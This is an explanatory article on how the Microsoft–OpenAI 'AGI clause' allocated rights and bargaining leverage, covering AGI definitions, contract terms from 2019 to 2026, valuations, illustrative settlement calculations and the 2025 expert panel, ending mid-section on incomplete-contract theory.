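# How declaring artificial general intelligence could shift power among AI developers, investors, cloud providers and regulators

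## What declaring AGI means and who has a stake in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, rather than one built for a single job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that several companies have said they intend to build AGI. One of them is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The term is loosely defined, which does little harm for most purposes but matters more when money depends on it. From 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft contained terms known as the AGI clause, which made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under terms like those, declaring AGI could move valuable rights from one company to another without any change in the technology.

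### The definition

The definition most often at issue comes from OpenAI's charter, which METR dates to 2018. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly used almost the same words and added a figure, which The Decoder, citing The Information, put at around $100 billion in returns for early investors.

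No test score can settle whether a system meets the charter's definition. A benchmark can provide evidence, but only after someone decides what the definition's terms mean. They have to decide which work counts as economically valuable, and whether that includes caring for children and parents, which most people do unpaid. "Most" is also ambiguous. A system might outperform people at nearly every office task but at very few tasks on a building site, and the answer would also depend on whether work is counted by jobs, hours or wages. "Humans" could mean the average worker or the best one. OpenAI doesn't say in the charter who should do the measuring.

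OpenAI's founders have not kept to one wording either. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a post announcing a new for-profit arm, Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "automated systems" where the charter has "highly autonomous" ones. Taken literally, that is a weaker requirement, since a system can be automated without being autonomous. When it announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) described an AGI as a system able to master a field to the level of a world expert, and to master more fields than any one human. A system could fit that description and still leave most of the economy's work to people. For example, it might know more law, chemistry and music than anyone alive but be unable to run a warehouse. METR also cites a 2023 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels of AGI. Anyone writing a contract around AGI would then have to specify which level counts.

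### A declaration, a remark and the capability itself

A formal declaration of AGI is an act under a contract, and it has effect because the parties agreed beforehand that it would. A chief executive's public claim that AGI has arrived may move share prices or alarm legislators, but it does not change contractual rights unless an agreement gives such statements that effect. The AGI remarks of September 2026 came five months after Microsoft and OpenAI had removed the AGI clause.

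A system that could do most economically valuable work would change wages, company revenues and the demand for computing whether or not anyone declared it AGI. A developer that would gain rights from a declaration has a reason to make one before it has such a system, while a developer that would lose money or partners has a reason to keep quiet about a system that already works. The terms that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in October 2025 partly addressed both cases. According to OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end after 2030 even if nobody had declared AGI by then.

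### Developers, investors and cloud providers

The developers that matter for these contracts are companies that train frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Investors supply the money, often in instalments (tranches) that fall due when the developer meets some condition. Cloud providers rent out the data centres where developers train and run their models.

One firm can hold more than one of these roles. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider as part of the same deal. OpenAI said it needed the capital to pay for computing. It planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as preferred partner, rather than build a product, the obvious way to cover the costs, because it thought that would change its focus. The licensing plan therefore already treated AGI as a boundary.

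Microsoft's commitment later grew to $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.8 billion by 31 March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). In the year to June 2026, Microsoft took in more than that, $24.1 billion, from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, according to CentrumXP, a Polish technology site that drew the figure from Microsoft's annual report. This covers both cloud services and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and is about 7% of the $331.8 billion in total revenue that Microsoft gives in the same report. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) uses the next quarterly filing to show that OpenAI brought in $10 billion that quarter, about 11% of the total and more than Xbox or search and advertising. Microsoft has to pay for chips and electricity out of this revenue, but the figures show how much it now earns as a supplier, apart from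 its shares in OpenAI.

Microsoft has also become a developer, launching three models that compete with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* In an internal email of April 2022, disclosed at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, feared that his company would end up like IBM, which built the personal computer but left the operating system to Microsoft, then a small supplier. Microsoft also owns part of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and recorded a gain of $3.2 billion on that investment in the quarter to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

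It is therefore hard to say whether Microsoft would want OpenAI to reach AGI first. Its shares in OpenAI would probably rise in value, and its data centres would get even more business from OpenAI, provided OpenAI remained a customer. But Microsoft's own models would fall behind, and while the AGI clause stood, it also risked losing rights it had paid for. A trigger usually affects only one of these interests, so the size of a company's shareholding is a poor guide to what it would lose.

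### The kinds of power at issue

The most direct stake is access to the models. A company with an intellectual property licence to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model in its own data centres and build products on it. Without such a licence, it is a customer whose price and terms the developer can change. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

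A revenue share gives one company a fixed percentage of another's sales, so a developer must pay it even in years when it makes a loss. Exclusivity is valuable mainly because it shuts out competitors. In October 2025 Microsoft still had the sole right to host OpenAI's API, the interface other companies' software uses to call the models, until AGI. Amazon and Google could not offer it to their own cloud customers. The Next Web reports that Microsoft has since given up its exclusive licence and now holds a non-exclusive one through 2032.

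Control over an AI developer does not closely match financial stakes. OpenAI's nonprofit parent owns about a quarter of the company but appoints its entire board. A partner with no board seats can still hold a veto through a contract. Microsoft, for example, had a right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing purchases until October 2025, and Fortune (2025) traced a restriction on OpenAI's ability to raise capital to its 2019 deal with Microsoft.

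OpenAI states in its charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, but courts normally enforce such a duty for a named beneficiary, and humanity can't sue. In practice, the public officials with the most influence over OpenAI's structure have been the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who spent nearly a year in talks with the company before it reorganised in 2025. According to Fortune, the concessions California obtained included promises to prioritise safety and to stay in the state.

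### From capped profit to ordinary shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control because it needed more capital than donors would give. Under what OpenAI called a capped-profit structure, investors in the subsidiary could earn a return up to a limit, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The limits were high. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which The Next Web describes from the same trial, put the return on a cumulative $13 billion investment at $92 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025. The Next Web calls this a projection, but the fixed annual increase makes it look more like a contractual ceiling.

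On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold the same type of ordinary stock, which gains value in proportion to the company's success. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

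The recapitalisation matters most if AGI makes OpenAI enormously profitable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the caps had let investors take $300 billion in all before the nonprofit received anything, and that OpenAI went on to earn $3 trillion for its owners. The nonprofit would have received the remaining $2.7 trillion, or 90%. With 26% of ordinary shares, it would receive $780 billion, plus whatever the warrant brings. If OpenAI earned only $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure but would receive $78 billion under the new one. The recapitalisation, which happened without anyone declaring AGI, therefore made the nonprofit better off if profits are modest and, unless the warrant makes up the difference, much worse off if they are enormous.

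At the closing, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion, and the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft would have held 32.5% without the preceding funding rounds. It still made an accounting profit on the smaller share because, as om.co explains, OpenAI's implied valuation rose faster than Microsoft's percentage fell.

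Later funding has changed the value of the stakes more clearly than their percentages. The October 2025 figures imply that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. By the time it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public in 2026, its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Issuing new shares to investors normally dilutes existing shareholders, but Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27% in its filing for March 2026 and, according to CentrumXP, in its annual report for June. That stake would be worth about $230 billion at the $852 billion valuation, but CentrumXP still gives the October 2025 value of $135 billion.

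The Foundation's percentage is less certain. Its tax filing shows $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the December 2026 New York Times article that reported these figures. For the percentage, the newspaper still relied on OpenAI's statement from October 2025. The Foundation's actual share may now be somewhat below 26%.

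### Three questions for any trigger

A trigger is an event that changes the parties' rights or duties under a contract or a law. To understand a trigger, we need to know what the condition is, who decides whether events have met it, and what changes hands when they do. The question of who decides tends to get the least attention, but it matters most with AGI because the condition is so vague that whoever judges it has most of the power.

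Under the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which the two companies have since replaced, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would end if OpenAI declared AGI and the expert panel verified the declaration. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that $22.5 billion from SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, depended on OpenAI completing its reorganisation. That is more money than most AGI triggers would have moved in a year, but the condition left little room for dispute because it is easy to establish whether a company has completed a reorganisation. The Foundation's warrant requires even less judgement, because its condition is a share price.

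OpenAI's charter also contains a trigger, but it answers the same questions poorly. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a project that is more likely than not to succeed within two years. OpenAI would then be giving the other project close to everything it has, including its staff's work and, presumably, its computing. But the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and does not say who would estimate the odds.

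## How the Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause gave OpenAI leverage

Unlike the promise in OpenAI's charter, the AGI clause specified who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Until October 2025, that was OpenAI's own board. Declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's future models, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. The board never did so, but OpenAI could threaten to, and Microsoft had to allow for that possibility whenever the two companies renegotiated.

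### The 2019 contract

The Microsoft–OpenAI contract stayed secret until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in the Musk trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

The contract's definition matches the charter's, except that the charter says "systems" and the contract says "system". Under the charter's wording, a collection of specialised programs, such as one for legal work and another for driving, might qualify together. Read literally, the contract requires a single system that does most economically valuable work by itself, which is a harder test. The lawyers may not have intended a difference, since contracts often state that the singular includes the plural, but a court would have had to consider the point if the companies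 had ever gone to court over a declaration.

In 2019 OpenAI said it could take Microsoft's money without giving up its mission because of the boundary at AGI. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

Microsoft also got a veto that the announcement did not mention. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed a majority of the limited partners, weighted by investment, and Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, so it could block any of them alone. GeekWire found that this right still held in 2025. So while OpenAI could end Microsoft's access to new models, Microsoft could stop OpenAI from reorganising.

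### What a declaration by the board would have done

Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board. It could have sued if it disagreed with an AGI declaration, but that would probably have meant a long legal battle, according to Futurism's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Microsoft might well have won. Some of its executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", and when a contract leaves a decision to one side, American courts often require that side to act in good faith.

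Winning in court several years later might not have helped Microsoft much, though. Unless a judge ordered otherwise, OpenAI could have withheld each new model during the case, and a model loses much of its commercial value once better ones come out. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause to early catastrophe bonds, in which investors take on an insurer's losses from a hurricane or flood in return for regular payments. Some of these bonds were vaguely worded, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their bond covered. A case that long, begun in mid-2025, would have ended in 2030, when Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology was due to expire anyway.

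Catastrophe bonds have since moved to conditions that are easier to observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. In mergers between drug companies, the buyer often promises a further payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date. The AGI clause had no comparable measurement or outside authority to settle whether its condition had been met.

Reports differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose:

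- Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming "null and void".
- GeekWire's account is narrower, with Microsoft losing only future models.
- A source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not anyone classed it as AGI, as The Decoder relates.

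GeekWire's version is the most plausible, partly because it draws on the court documents. It also fits a later report in The Information, *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, that Microsoft had access through 2030 but OpenAI's board could move to cut it off. Microsoft would have had much less reason to spend 2025 trying to remove the clause if its access had been unconditional.

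On that reading, Microsoft kept the models it already had. This mattered in practice because a licence could mean possession of the model itself. In October 2020, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, texted Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3, an early language model, to use in its own products. The message is among the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Microsoft could keep running such a copy during a dispute, but it needed OpenAI to hand over the next model. Microsoft also earned income from renting computing to OpenAI, and none of these accounts describes a declaration ending that income.

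The board that held this power was small and not always well informed. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that such a release could happen without the board's knowledge. The board could also have missed AGI, or have depended on Altman to tell it. But the directors could act without him. In November 2023 they fired him, and Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest investor, heard about it 10 to 15 minutes before he did. They could presumably have declared AGI with as little warning to Microsoft.

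After that weekend, Microsoft had more influence over the board than its contract gave it. While negotiating his return, Altman asked Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, about possible new directors. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another. Microsoft still had no vote on whether to declare AGI, but it had helped screen some of the directors who would decide.

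### The profit test added in 2023

Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 added a second test, called "sufficient AGI". The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were allowed to receive under the capped-profit structure. The board could decide this before the AI had earned the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method for determining whether the AI could earn it.

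Microsoft's maximum return was $92 billion at the time, nearly all of the roughly $100 billion that The Information reported for the earliest investors together. The January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gives the same figure. GeekWire describes it as a projected return and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes it as a target, but The Decoder's account supports reading it as a cap. Three of the annual 20% increases would have raised the cap to about $159 billion, so if the test for "sufficient AGI" followed the cap, it became harder to meet each year.

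The difficulty of meeting a profit target depends heavily on the period over which the profits accumulate, even though a dollar figure looks more precise than "most economically valuable work". A business that earns $5 billion a year reaches $100 billion in 20 years, and plenty of ordinary companies have done that without anything like AGI. Reaching the same total in five years takes $20 billion a year. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so any finding would have rested on forecasts of prices, costs and competition. The choice of assumptions could have let OpenAI pass a fairly ordinary product or Microsoft reject an extraordinary one.

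Microsoft's approval therefore mattered, but WIRED, the technology magazine, reported in 2025 that Microsoft could not unreasonably withhold it. Microsoft had a say but not a veto, since OpenAI could have asked a court to find a refusal unreasonable. The profit test also shifted the burden of going to court to OpenAI, which would have had to sue to get past a refusal. Under the charter's definition, Microsoft would have had to sue to undo a declaration.

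It is less clear how the two tests fitted together. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI "only when" its systems could generate these profits. Read literally, this means the profit test replaced or at least supplemented the charter's definition, and the board could no longer cut Microsoft off by itself. Accounts from 2025 treat the two tests as separate, with the board still free to declare AGI under the charter's definition. The second reading fits Microsoft's behaviour better, because Microsoft would have had little to fear from an early declaration if its agreement had been necessary for one.

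Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, had described a similar ending in a 2023 hypothetical that Willison quotes. In it, OpenAI builds a superintelligence, and its investors, who had agreed to a cap on their returns, have no legal way to ask for more. The company's new leaders send them a cheque for the capped amount and end the relationship. They then return to the nonprofit's mission, which goes so well that nobody needs Microsoft's products any more.

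Levine's investors receive everything they were promised. For Microsoft, $92 billion would have been about seven times the $13 billion it committed. But Microsoft could have fared worse under the AGI clause. The profit test required only that a system be capable of generating the capped return, and a declaration under the charter's definition did not depend on returns at all. In either case, Microsoft might have stopped being OpenAI's licensee years before it was paid.

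### The bar on Microsoft building AGI

The agreement also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. That restriction would make losing access to OpenAI's future products more serious, because Microsoft couldn't develop its own AGI to replace them.

The ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI had the same problem of definition as the rest of the clause. Microsoft could build AI models, but it was hard to tell from the contract when improving a model became pursuing AGI. The ban's effect also depended on its scope. If it covered only the use of OpenAI's intellectual property, Microsoft could have started afresh with its own researchers, with a delay of some years, whereas a ban on any attempt at AGI would have ruled out even that.

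Under the broader ban, a declaration could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's new models while it was still barred from building its own equivalent. If the board had declared AGI in 2027, Microsoft would have kept OpenAI's older models but waited up to three years before it could try to replace the newer ones. It might have argued that the ban should lapse once OpenAI had AGI, but it would probably have had to go to court over that too. It could also have licensed a rival's models, but it would have been a customer again, subject to the rival's terms.

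Microsoft could also have responded by hiring OpenAI's staff, as it had prepared to do in November 2023. Within about a day of Altman's firing, its lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary to employ them. Microsoft estimated that matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion. OpenAI's board had the legal power to cut Microsoft off, but most of OpenAI's value was in people who could leave. Many of them might have gone to Microsoft if they thought an AGI declaration was dishonest or if it threatened the value of their shares.

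OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's computers. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, wrote in early 2026 that the company had relied on a single computing provider three years earlier. A hostile AGI declaration in 2023 would therefore have targeted the only company that provided the computing for ChatGPT. The threat of one became more believable as OpenAI found other suppliers.

### Why both sides signed

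The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Internal emails suggest the same. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote in early 2018 that he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI" on a visit to OpenAI. Bill Gates preferred that Microsoft build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott wanted the deal because they thought OpenAI's language models were promising and because Scott had become "very, very worried" after studying how far Microsoft was behind Google.

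Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, was not much troubled by the cap on returns, which she wrote in July 2019 was "larger than 90% of public companies". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected the main income to come from selling it computing power, which did not depend on the licence.

OpenAI's leaders thought AGI was a real possibility. The term sheet that Altman sent to Musk in August 2018 advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". A company that believed this would not want to sell its rights to AGI in advance for $1 billion.

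Two parties with forecasts this far apart can both expect to gain from a conditional promise, even though at least one forecast must be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rights to OpenAI's models after AGI would be worth $50 billion. If Microsoft put the chance of AGI during the contract at 1%, giving up those rights would cost it $0.5 billion in expectation. If OpenAI put the chance at 20%, keeping them would be worth $10 billion. If Microsoft conceded the clause in return for something worth between $0.5 billion and $10 billion, such as better licensing terms, both companies would expect to come out ahead.

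Microsoft's estimate, however, accounted only for the chance that AGI would arrive. The clause depended on a declaration by OpenAI's board, which the board could make without OpenAI having achieved AGI.

### The dispute of 2025

By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to replace its capped-profit structure, and funding led by SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the reorganisation. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause, and OpenAI's need for consent gave it the best opportunity to do so.

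Altman and others at OpenAI believed that they would soon be able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Nadella had called claims to have reached AGI "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed a different test, growth in the world economy of 10% a year. That test is much harder to meet than the charter's, because a system could outperform people at most work for some years before companies had reorganised enough for economic growth to show it.

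OpenAI's executives reportedly considered a much easier test: declaring AGI when they released a coding agent, a program that writes software with little supervision, if it surpassed an advanced human programmer. Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft* noted that Altman had acknowledged that existing technology was not built for AGI. The argument looks weak under the 2019 definition, because programming is only one kind of economically valuable work. Even if such an agent could write the software to automate everything else, as OpenAI might have argued, it would have made AGI possible rather than been AGI itself. The profit test suited a coding agent better, since companies spend heavily on programmers, but it also required Microsoft's approval.

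The same dispute came to involve an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which WIRED reported on in June 2025. The paper sorted AI systems into stages and is separate from the five levels that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. Some people who spoke to the magazine connected the delay in publishing it with the Microsoft negotiations, because a published scale could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. Others said that the paper did not meet OpenAI's technical standards, and a spokesperson described it as an early attempt at terminology rather than a scientific paper.

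Both explanations may be true, and either way OpenAI had a reason to prefer a vague definition of AGI. If it had published a five-step scale and placed its current models on the second step, Microsoft's lawyers could have cited the scale in court to challenge any declaration of AGI made soon afterwards. Without a published scale, the board only had to meet the one-sentence definition in OpenAI's charter.

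Microsoft could also wait. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that it was prepared to walk away from the talks and rely on its existing contract, which ran to 2030. That would have left OpenAI with its old structure and SoftBank's money in doubt. It would also have left the AGI clause in place, so Microsoft must have thought that an early declaration was unlikely or that a court would overturn it. In public, the two companies said talks were continuing and they were optimistic about working together "for years to come".

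### What a declaration in 2027 might have cost Microsoft

The revenue share is the easiest part of the loss to quantify. Reuters reported in 2026 that, under the terms then in force, the share was about 20% of OpenAI's revenue and the payments would essentially stop at AGI. The illustrative example below assumes that the payments would otherwise have continued to the end of 2030, that OpenAI declares AGI on the last day of 2027, and that the declaration stands. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and the example assumes that this growth slows.

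| Year | Assumed OpenAI revenue | Microsoft's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $35 billion | $7 billion |
| 2027 | $60 billion | $12 billion |
| 2028 | $90 billion | $18 billion |
| 2029 | $130 billion | $26 billion |
| 2030 | $180 billion | $36 billion |

Microsoft would lose the last three payments, which total $80 billion, or about $68 billion when discounted at 10% a year to the date of the declaration. Nearly half of the $80 billion comes from 2030, so the estimate depends heavily on how long OpenAI keeps growing.

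Microsoft would get some of this back as a shareholder. It has held 27% of OpenAI's ordinary shares since October 2025, so about $22 billion of the $80 billion that OpenAI kept would indirectly belong to Microsoft, reducing its net loss to about $58 billion. Under the older capped-profit structure, the extra money would have been worth less to Microsoft, or nothing once Microsoft's returns had reached their cap.

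None of this includes the loss of access to OpenAI's new models, which could be a larger loss. Microsoft sold OpenAI's technology through Azure and built it into Copilot, its family of AI assistants. If customers left because rivals had better models, Microsoft would lose sales that were never part of the revenue share.

### How an unlikely declaration changes a settlement

The clause could give OpenAI leverage in negotiations even if its legal case was weak. Take the $80 billion from the example and ignore Microsoft's shareholding. Suppose both companies agree on the following invented odds. If they do not settle, there is a 20% chance that OpenAI will declare AGI at the end of 2027. If it does, Microsoft will sue, and there is a 25% chance that the courts will uphold the declaration. The fight will cost each company $10 billion, mostly in lost customers and delayed investment rather than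 legal fees.

There is then only a 5% chance that OpenAI both declares AGI and wins. But if it declares, it can expect to gain 25% of $80 billion, or $20 billion. Subtracting the $10 billion cost of the fight leaves $10 billion, so declaring is worthwhile. Microsoft can expect to lose the same $20 billion and pay another $10 billion for the fight, or $30 billion in all. Since there is a 20% chance of a declaration, the clause is worth $2 billion to OpenAI today and costs Microsoft $6 billion.

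Microsoft should therefore be willing to pay up to $6 billion to remove the clause, and OpenAI should accept anything above $2 billion. If they settle on the midpoint, OpenAI gets $4 billion for giving up a declaration that it would probably never have made and would probably have failed to defend in court. In the actual talks, OpenAI's bank, Goldman Sachs, valued the company at $353 billion, so $4 billion would have been about 1% of its shares.

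OpenAI's threat to declare AGI has to be believable to Microsoft. If the fight would cost OpenAI more than $20 billion, OpenAI would expect to lose money by declaring AGI, and Microsoft could ignore the threat unless it thought the board might act for other reasons. OpenAI's nonprofit board might have done so because it had a duty to humanity. In 2023, its directors put most of the company's value at risk within a weekend by firing Sam Altman.

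Different forecasts make a settlement harder to reach. Suppose Microsoft still puts the chance of a declaration at 20%, but OpenAI, which expects AGI soon, puts it at 60%. OpenAI now values the clause at 60% of $10 billion, or $6 billion, which is the most Microsoft will pay. If OpenAI's estimate were any higher, no price would suit both companies. The gap between their forecasts had made the clause easy to agree on in 2019, but a similar gap made it expensive to remove by 2025.

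Microsoft's veto over the reorganisation changes the calculation again, because the companies were negotiating over the reorganisation and the AGI clause at the same time. This example keeps the shared estimate of 20% and assumes that the reorganisation is worth $20 billion to OpenAI and nothing to Microsoft. Without the clause, splitting the difference would have OpenAI pay Microsoft $10 billion for its approval. With the clause, OpenAI would still pay, because it needs the deal more, but it would pay $6 billion, saving $4 billion. The companies settled in October 2025, when Microsoft approved the reorganisation and OpenAI's board gave up the power to decide alone that AGI had arrived.

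## The expert panel of 2025 and the end of the clause in 2026

OpenAI's board gave up its sole power to declare AGI because the company needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. Microsoft's only formal say was its veto over "Major Decisions", which covered the restructuring. "We have no role, to be super clear," Michael Wetter testified about OpenAI's board. The veto gave Microsoft little leverage until 27 December 2024, when OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure. Microsoft could then ask for changes to any part of the contract in return for its consent.

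### The price of Microsoft's consent

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to settle the final terms. A central issue was how much OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued it at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion, according to court filings that GeekWire reviewed.

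The lower valuation, which came from Microsoft's bank, favored Microsoft because the company was exchanging a capped claim for a percentage of ordinary shares, and a capped claim is worth a larger percentage of a company when the company's valuation is lower. A hypothetical $50 billion claim would be 14% of OpenAI at Goldman's valuation and between 28% and 41% at Morgan Stanley's. The memorandum gave Microsoft 32.5%.

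OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The published terms did not make that commitment depend on AGI, so Microsoft would have kept the business after a declaration. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. It also agreed that OpenAI could serve US national security customers on any cloud and could release some models with open weights, meaning anyone may download and run them.

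### The terms of 28 October 2025

Press summaries tended to conflate two kinds of intellectual property that the agreement treated separately. Microsoft's rights to models and products, which it held through 2032, covered what a company needs to run a model and train it further for a particular use: the architecture, the weights, and the code for inference and fine-tuning. These rights included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware.

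OpenAI's published summary defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Microsoft's rights to it would end when the expert panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. A company with a model's weights but not these methods can sell the model for years but may struggle to build its successor.

OpenAI also counted as research IP any models "intended for internal deployment or research only". This might have mattered more than the rest of the definition, because a developer's strongest system may be one that it uses for its own research and never sells. If OpenAI had built AGI, had the panel verify it and then kept it in-house, Microsoft's licence to post-AGI models would not have covered it. GeekWire's summary, that Microsoft's IP rights ran through 2032 "regardless", is therefore right only for the models OpenAI sold.

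Until AGI, Microsoft's licence was exclusive and only Azure could host OpenAI's API. OpenAI could now develop products with other companies, but any that worked through the API had to run on Azure. The revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period than before. OpenAI announced no other end date, so without a verified declaration the payments might have gone on indefinitely.

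The agreement also lifted the reported bar on Microsoft building AGI, which it could now pursue alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI said only that these were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The thresholds probably worked as a ceiling, which would have become more restrictive as the industry grew. If the largest systems of 2025 quadrupled in size annually, they would overtake a ceiling set at ten times their original size in less than two years.

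OpenAI's summary is inconsistent about when these rights change. Exclusivity lasts "until" AGI, the compute thresholds apply until someone declares it, and the revenue share lasts until the panel verifies it. The contract may be more precise. On a literal reading of the summary, if the panel had taken six months to review a declaration, Microsoft would have been free of the thresholds immediately and kept collecting its revenue share. It would have been unclear whether Amazon could host the API during those six months.

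### What the companies never published about the panel

OpenAI described the panel's role in a single sentence. Under that wording, the panel only verified declarations of AGI, so it could not act until OpenAI made one. Microsoft could not call in the panel, but it had little reason to want to, since it kept its exclusivity and revenue share as long as OpenAI made no declaration. Later accounts were less precise about the panel's role. GeekWire wrote that the panel itself had to make the declaration, while Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, described the declaration as a joint decision by OpenAI and Microsoft.

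The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or who would choose them. Few people are competent to judge a frontier model, and many of them have worked for OpenAI, Microsoft or a competitor, or own shares in one. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one member and those two choose a third. Under that method, the third member would probably have decided any close case, so the companies' main dispute would have been over who that member was.

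They did not publish a standard of proof either. A panel that thought it 60% likely that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work should verify the declaration if the standard is "more likely than not", but refuse if it is "clear and convincing evidence". It is also not known whether the panel could have run the model itself or would have had to rely on OpenAI's own tests.

Each month the panel deliberated in 2027 would also have been worth about $1 billion to Microsoft, whose revenue share that year would be $12 billion on the illustrative figures used earlier. Without a deadline, Microsoft would have had a financial incentive to ask for more tests.

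The companies also did not say whether the loser could appeal. American courts seldom overturn an arbitrator's award, but if the panel's job was only to find technical facts, a judge might still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant. The companies would then have been back in the kind of lawsuit the panel was meant to prevent.

### Contracts that depend on a signal

Economists modeled this kind of contract long before anyone wrote one about AGI. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) considers an entrepreneur who has a project but no money, and an investor who can pay for it. The investor cares only about cash, while the entrepreneur also gets a private benefit from the project, such as satisfaction or reputation. Both will later learn how good the project is, but they won't be able to prove it in court, so the contract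 cannot depend on it directly.

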